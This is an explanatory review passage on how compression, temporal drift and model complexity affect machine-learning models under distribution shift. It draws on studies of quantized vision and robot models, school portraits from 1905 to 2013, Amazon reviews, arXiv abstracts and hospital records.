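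In *Recti-Q*, Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026) found such losses in image classifiers. Storing the weights of the vision transformer DeiT-S in 4 bits cut its size from 84 to 26 megabytes and its accuracy on ImageNet from 79.9% to 78.9%. On images with greatly altered contrast, accuracy fell from 39.5% to 33.8%. The odds of a correct answer fell by 5% on ordinary images and 22% on the altered ones, so the difference is not explained by accuracies moving more easily in the middle of the scale. These results were among the worst in the study. A ResNet-50 lost almost no accuracy, but the method shrank it only from 98 to 91 megabytes.

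A small add-on trained only on ordinary images recovered almost half of the accuracy that the compressed transformer had lost on contrast. The same add-on raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on one kind of noise by 7.4 points, though compression had lowered it by only 0.2, so the add-on seems to do more than repair the damage from compression.

Lower precision does not always reduce robustness. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) reports that quantized vision-language models did better than the originals on noise, blur and bad weather, with an average relative gain of 8.9%, but worse on sketches and other changes of style. It attributes this to rounding, which removes fine detail and so helps when that detail is noise but hurts when it is informative. *Recti-Q* found losses on both sketches and noise, so the effect on noise must depend on the model or the method of rounding.

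The most extensive test for robots is *LoopQ* (Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin, 2026), which ran more than 180,000 simulated episodes with four models that turn images and instructions into robot arm movements. Several compressed models showed no significant loss on the standard test but lost 1.5 to 4.3 points when the team changed things like the camera angle, lighting or wording of the instruction. Most of these losses came from two compression methods designed for robots. One model, compressed to 4 bits with such a method, lost 0.4 points on the standard test, which was within the margin of error, and 2.3 points under the changes. A general-purpose 4-bit method lost nothing under the same changes. Plain rounding did as well as the more elaborate general-purpose methods on all four models.

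In *Models Out Of Line* (2022), Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues pruned three kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10, removing 50% to 95% of their parameters. The pruned networks' accuracy on newly collected photographs still mostly followed their accuracy on the standard test images. Their accuracy on images with added noise did not, and pruning could make a network more or less robust, depending on its architecture and on how the team chose which parameters to remove.

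Compression also does not reliably make models run faster. The compressed robot models in *LoopQ* needed a half to a third of the memory, but with standard software on a data-centre processor, two of them ran 1.06 to 1.58 times slower than the originals. Converting the stored numbers back takes time, and in one model the part that used most of the processor's time had stayed at full precision. Some versions ran up to 14% faster on a cheaper processor, but every 4-bit version was slower on a computer built for robots.

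## Models trained on the past and tested on later years

A model's inputs can gradually change even when its task stays the same, because hairstyles, slang and research topics change while its parameters stay fixed. Researchers call this temporal drift, and it often combines covariate, label and concept shifts. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) measured its effect on image and text models of many designs and concluded that the most accurate models lose accuracy fastest. On their image test, however, the models that lost accuracy fastest were still the most accurate in later years.

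### The drift matrix

The images are 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013, and the task is to tell male from female students. An earlier benchmark, *Wild-Time* (2022), had split such portraits once, at 1970. Holzinger and Colletti instead trained a new model for each of 104 years, using all portraits up to and including that year, and tested it on every year. The results form a drift matrix:

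M_ij = accuracy on portraits from year j after training on all years up to i

The team kept 30% of each year's portraits out of training, so it could also test models on years they had trained on. Three numbers summarize the matrix:

ordinary accuracy = average of all M_ii

later accuracy = average of all M_ij with j > i

decay = ordinary accuracy − later accuracy

In the row for the 1944 cutoff, the largest residual network (a convolutional network with connections that skip layers) correctly classified 98.4% of the held-out portraits from 1944. Its average over the years after 1944 was 82.9%, a decay of 15.5 points. A single row is noisy because the collection has about 365 portraits per year, so the 98.4% was probably measured on little more than a hundred of them.

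### School portraits from 1905 to 2013

The team trained four network families from scratch in three sizes, with roughly 0.1, 0.5 and 2 million parameters. Each cell lists the results for the small, medium and large versions, in that order. Ordinary accuracy is the sum of the other two columns.

| Family | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Later accuracy (%) | Decay (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 69.4 / 85.7 / 84.9 | 62.3 / 73.0 / 72.7 | 7.1 / 12.7 / 12.2 |
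| Convolutional network | 87.0 / 92.3 / 92.7 | 74.7 / 78.4 / 79.0 | 12.3 / 13.9 / 13.7 |
| Residual network | 87.3 / 88.9 / 90.0 | 75.0 / 75.8 / 76.1 | 12.3 / 13.1 / 13.9 |
| Vision transformer | 74.2 / 76.2 / 68.3 | 64.6 / 66.1 / 60.3 | 9.6 / 10.1 / 8.0 |

They also took nine pre-trained encoders with 22 to 93 million parameters, froze them and trained only a linear classifier on their outputs.

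| Frozen encoder | Pre-training | Later accuracy | Decay (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-S | labelled photographs | 70.6% | 9.2 |
| CLIP | captioned images | 64.1% | 9.1 |
| EVA02 | filling in hidden parts of images | 63.4% | 9.3 |
| DINOv2 | images without labels | 62.7% | 9.8 |
| SigLIP | captioned images | 62.4% | 9.2 |
| ResNet-50 | labelled photographs | 61.9% | 8.7 |
| ViT-S/16 | labelled photographs | 61.8% | 10.4 |
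| MAE | filling in hidden parts of images | 59.0% | 8.4 |
| DINOv3 | images without labels | 57.9% | 7.9 |

Holzinger and Colletti attribute the pattern to inductive bias. Convolutional networks are good at finding small local details that separate the two groups in a given period, but these details are often the first to go out of date. Frozen encoders rely on coarser features, so their performance starts lower but declines more slowly.

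The team mapped which pixels most affected each network's output. When the training data ran to 1970 instead of 1950, a convolutional network's sensitivity narrowed from the cheeks and mouth to two spots at the eyes, whereas a perceptron's stayed spread over the whole picture. These maps don't show that eyes changed faster than hair or clothing, for example. The team calls the analysis descriptive and says it does not isolate the cues responsible.

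### Accurate models lose more but stay ahead

Eight of the 21 models had a decay of more than 12 points, and these were also the eight most accurate in later years. The large convolutional network lost almost twice as many points as the smallest perceptron but was still 17 points more accurate. The models with the lowest decay were among the least accurate in those years.

Much of the pattern follows from the models' ordinary accuracy, since a model close to guessing has little accuracy to lose. In a calculation from the published averages, multiplying a model's ordinary accuracy by 0.57 on the probit scale predicts its later accuracy to within 1.5 points for 20 of the 21 models. For the large convolutional network, with an ordinary accuracy of 92.7%, the predicted later accuracy is 79.6% and the actual figure is 79.0%. For the smallest perceptron, which starts at 69.4%, the prediction is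 61.4% and the actual figure is 62.3%. The exception, ConvNeXt-S, did about 2 points better than predicted. Relative to this trend, architecture and size gave almost no effective robustness, much as Miller and colleagues had found for most image classifiers.

The averages also mix the effects of ageing with those of a shortage of training data. The model trained on 1905 alone contributes 103 tests to later accuracy and the model trained up to 2012 contributes one, but both count equally towards ordinary accuracy. Later accuracy therefore gives more weight to models that had seen few portraits. Those trained only on 1905 averaged between 45% and 51% on later years, roughly chance.

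Frozen encoders lost accuracy more slowly on the overall average, but not for every cutoff. With a cutoff of 1944, they lost the most, 21.4 points on average, compared with 16.7 for the convolutional networks. CLIP and the small convolutional network had similar accuracy on portraits from 1944 (94.3% and 95.0%), but on later portraits CLIP averaged 69.9% and the convolutional network 79.1%. With a cutoff of 1978, most models did better on later portraits than on those from 1978.

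### What the encoders had already seen

The frozen encoders in the 1944 row had almost certainly been pre-trained on images of people with the hairstyles and clothes of later decades. Holzinger and Colletti give no dates for the pre-training data, but CLIP's training images and ImageNet both came from the web. The test therefore can't show how well pre-training prepares a model for photos taken after its pre-training data was collected.

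This head start makes the encoders' low scores more surprising, especially since frozen encoders had helped so much in the driving simulator. The encoders may have scored low because the team shrank the portraits to 32 by 32 pixels, far smaller than the images many encoders are built for. The linear classifier, which had at most a few thousand parameters, may also have been unable to make full use of the encoders' outputs.

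### Amazon reviews and arXiv abstracts

For text, the team used 300,000 Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, divided into half-year periods, and abstracts from 2000 to 2025 on arXiv, an online archive of research papers. All the networks it trained for these tasks processed the output of the same frozen RoBERTa, a 2019 transformer that turns each token into a vector, so the comparison is between these small networks rather than between whole language models.

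In the Amazon test, a model predicts a review's rating from one to five stars. The score is the squared error, averaged so that each of the five ratings counts equally, and lower is better.

| Model | Ordinary error | Later error | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| Small recurrent network (reads tokens in order) | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Medium recurrent network | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.13 |
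| Medium perceptron (ignores word order) | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| DeBERTa-v3 (frozen, with a linear layer) | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.04 |

Holzinger and Colletti write that the ranking reverses far enough into the future, with the closest-fitting models among the least accurate. This happened to the recurrent networks trained only on reviews from the first half of 2014, which had an average later error of 1.10, against 0.99 for the perceptrons. When trained on reviews up to mid-2017, the recurrent networks again had the lower later error (0.79 against 0.82). Averaged over all cutoffs, the two models with the lowest ordinary error also had the lowest later error.

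The arXiv task is to assign papers to seven subject areas, such as computer vision and quantum physics. The score is the chance, averaged over subjects, that the model ranks a paper on the subject above one that is not. Architecture made little difference among the twelve networks built on RoBERTa, which scored between 93.9% and 95.2% in later years, with decays of 2.7 to 3.4 points. Eight frozen encoders with only a linear layer ranged more widely, from 84.4% to 94.9%.

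The choice of encoder mattered more than the network on top of it, but no encoder was consistently stable. DeBERTa-v3 had the smallest decay on Amazon and the second largest on arXiv. The dates are also a problem, because a model "trained up to 2000" used an encoder from 2019, whose training data probably contained much of the later vocabulary. Holzinger and Colletti give this as one reason why performance fell so little on the later abstracts.

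### The argument for deliberately simple models

*Epistemic Compression* (Lukas, 2026) goes further and argues that simpler models are the right choice in fields where the rules change, such as medicine and finance. Old data loses its value in these fields, so a developer can never collect enough of it to support a complex model, and the extra capacity fits temporary patterns. Lukas defines complexity as the number of independent quantities that describe a model's behaviour, so a model with many parameters can still be simple if its architecture constrains it.

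The data limit is

usable examples = useful lifetime of the data × examples collected per year

For deaths in intensive care, Lukas estimates a lifetime of three years and 7,000 stays a year, which gives 21,000 usable stays. The estimated requirement is at least 1,200, so by this formula there is plenty of data. But Lukas says that shifts raise the requirement and that the lifetime starts again with every new treatment guideline, and does not quantify either effect.

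Lukas tested the idea on intensive-care records by comparing a logistic regression that used nine measurements with a neural network that used all the numerical ones. Each score is the probability that the model ranks a patient who died above one who survived.

| Model | 2008–2014 (training) | 2015–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.733 | 0.716 | 0.739 |
| Neural network | 0.954 | 0.740 | 0.760 |

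The neural network ranked patients better than the regression in both later periods, so a hospital would have had reason to prefer it. Lukas favors the regression because its score hardly changed, but the network's 0.954 seems to come from the patients it was trained on. In that case, some of the network's drop is ordinary overfitting rather than an effect of time.

The evidence from loans is better. A transformer trained on loans from 2011 and 2012 fell from 0.720 to 0.681 when tested on loans from 2015 and 2016, while a regression on eight expert-chosen features improved to about 0.69. A model of intermediate complexity, built from many small decision trees, started near the transformer's score and lost only 0.020. That would leave it at about 0.70, so the simplest model may not have been the best here either.

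Lukas also scored 15 fields by how stable they are and reports that this score indicated which kind of model had the smaller drop in 13 of them. Simple models had the smaller drop in eight of the ten unstable fields and performed better under shift in six, including sepsis prediction and hospital readmission. These results are a useful warning against assuming that a complex model will do better, but Lukas describes the survey as exploratory, and its comparisons come from very different studies.

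Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023) found the opposite in another study of hospital records, *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*. They pre-trained networks on records from set periods, such as 2009 to 2012, and then froze their weights. On tasks where predictions got worse with time, the pre-trained transformer's score fell by an average of 3% after five to nine years, compared with 7% for a logistic regression on counts of diagnoses, tests and treatments. More pre-training data helped further, but Guo and colleagues warn that their larger datasets also included records from later years.

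Lukas argues that scaling laws describe fixed distributions, not shifted ones. This is true of laws fitted only to loss on data like the training data, but researchers have also fitted them to shifted data, as Suomela and colleagues did for pavement robots in new places. These laws don't show whether a larger model's performance declines more slowly over time.

### When fresh data matters more than the choice of model

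Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, tested language models on news articles and scientific abstracts from 2018 and 2019. They trained one model on text up to September 2017 and another on the same amount of text, including some from the test years. The model trained on older text had 6% to 16% higher perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between, and the gap widened month by month. Increasing the model from 287 million to 448 million parameters lowered perplexity by 5.5% but did not significantly slow the decline over time. By late 2019, the smaller model trained on recent text predicted news better than the larger model trained only on older text.

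Later work confirms the effect of age on newer collections of web text. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained separate models with 411 million parameters on text from single years and calculated

excess loss = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

where L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t after training on year s. Excess loss grew with the distance between the years, and it grew faster when the test year came after the training year. Some of this reflects changes in how the web archive gathers pages, which it expanded considerably in 2017.

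Both studies kept the amount of text equal, but in the drift matrix every later cutoff adds data, so better results could come from newer examples or from having more examples.

Fresh training data helps more when the correct answer has changed over time. Lazaridou and colleagues' models got much worse at naming government officials in 2019 as their training text got older. When the question came with a news article that contained the answer, a model one year out of date did as well as a current one. Fresh data also made little difference to predicting ratings from Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops. In *WILDS* (2020), models trained on reviews from 2006 to 2013 trailed those trained on reviews from the test years by at most 3.1%.

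On the school portraits, the choice of model mattered more than decades of additional data. Convolutional networks trained on data up to 1944 averaged 80.3% on later years, while vision transformers trained on data up to 1978 averaged 73.7%, although the transformers were tested on fewer and more recent years.

Where labels are expensive, labelling recent examples can improve accuracy on later data. Thomas and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model to identify the causes of software vulnerabilities. Training on examples from only the latest year, rather than the same number from all earlier years, raised accuracy in the following year by an average of 2.63 points. Discarding older data does not always help, however. In pre-training, keeping only the last five years of web text usually improved results on new web pages and medical abstracts but brought no clear benefit on arXiv.

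Test results also become less useful for choosing a model as they get older. Thomas and colleagues compared 19 models at classifying arXiv papers from their titles. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters always had the best average over all past years, but a Qwen model with 32 billion did best in ten of the eleven years they tried to predict. When they had to choose between pre-training on all years and on the last five, they picked the better option 97% of the time using the most recent year's test. For web text, using a test from five years earlier, they did so only 51% of the time, which is close to chance.
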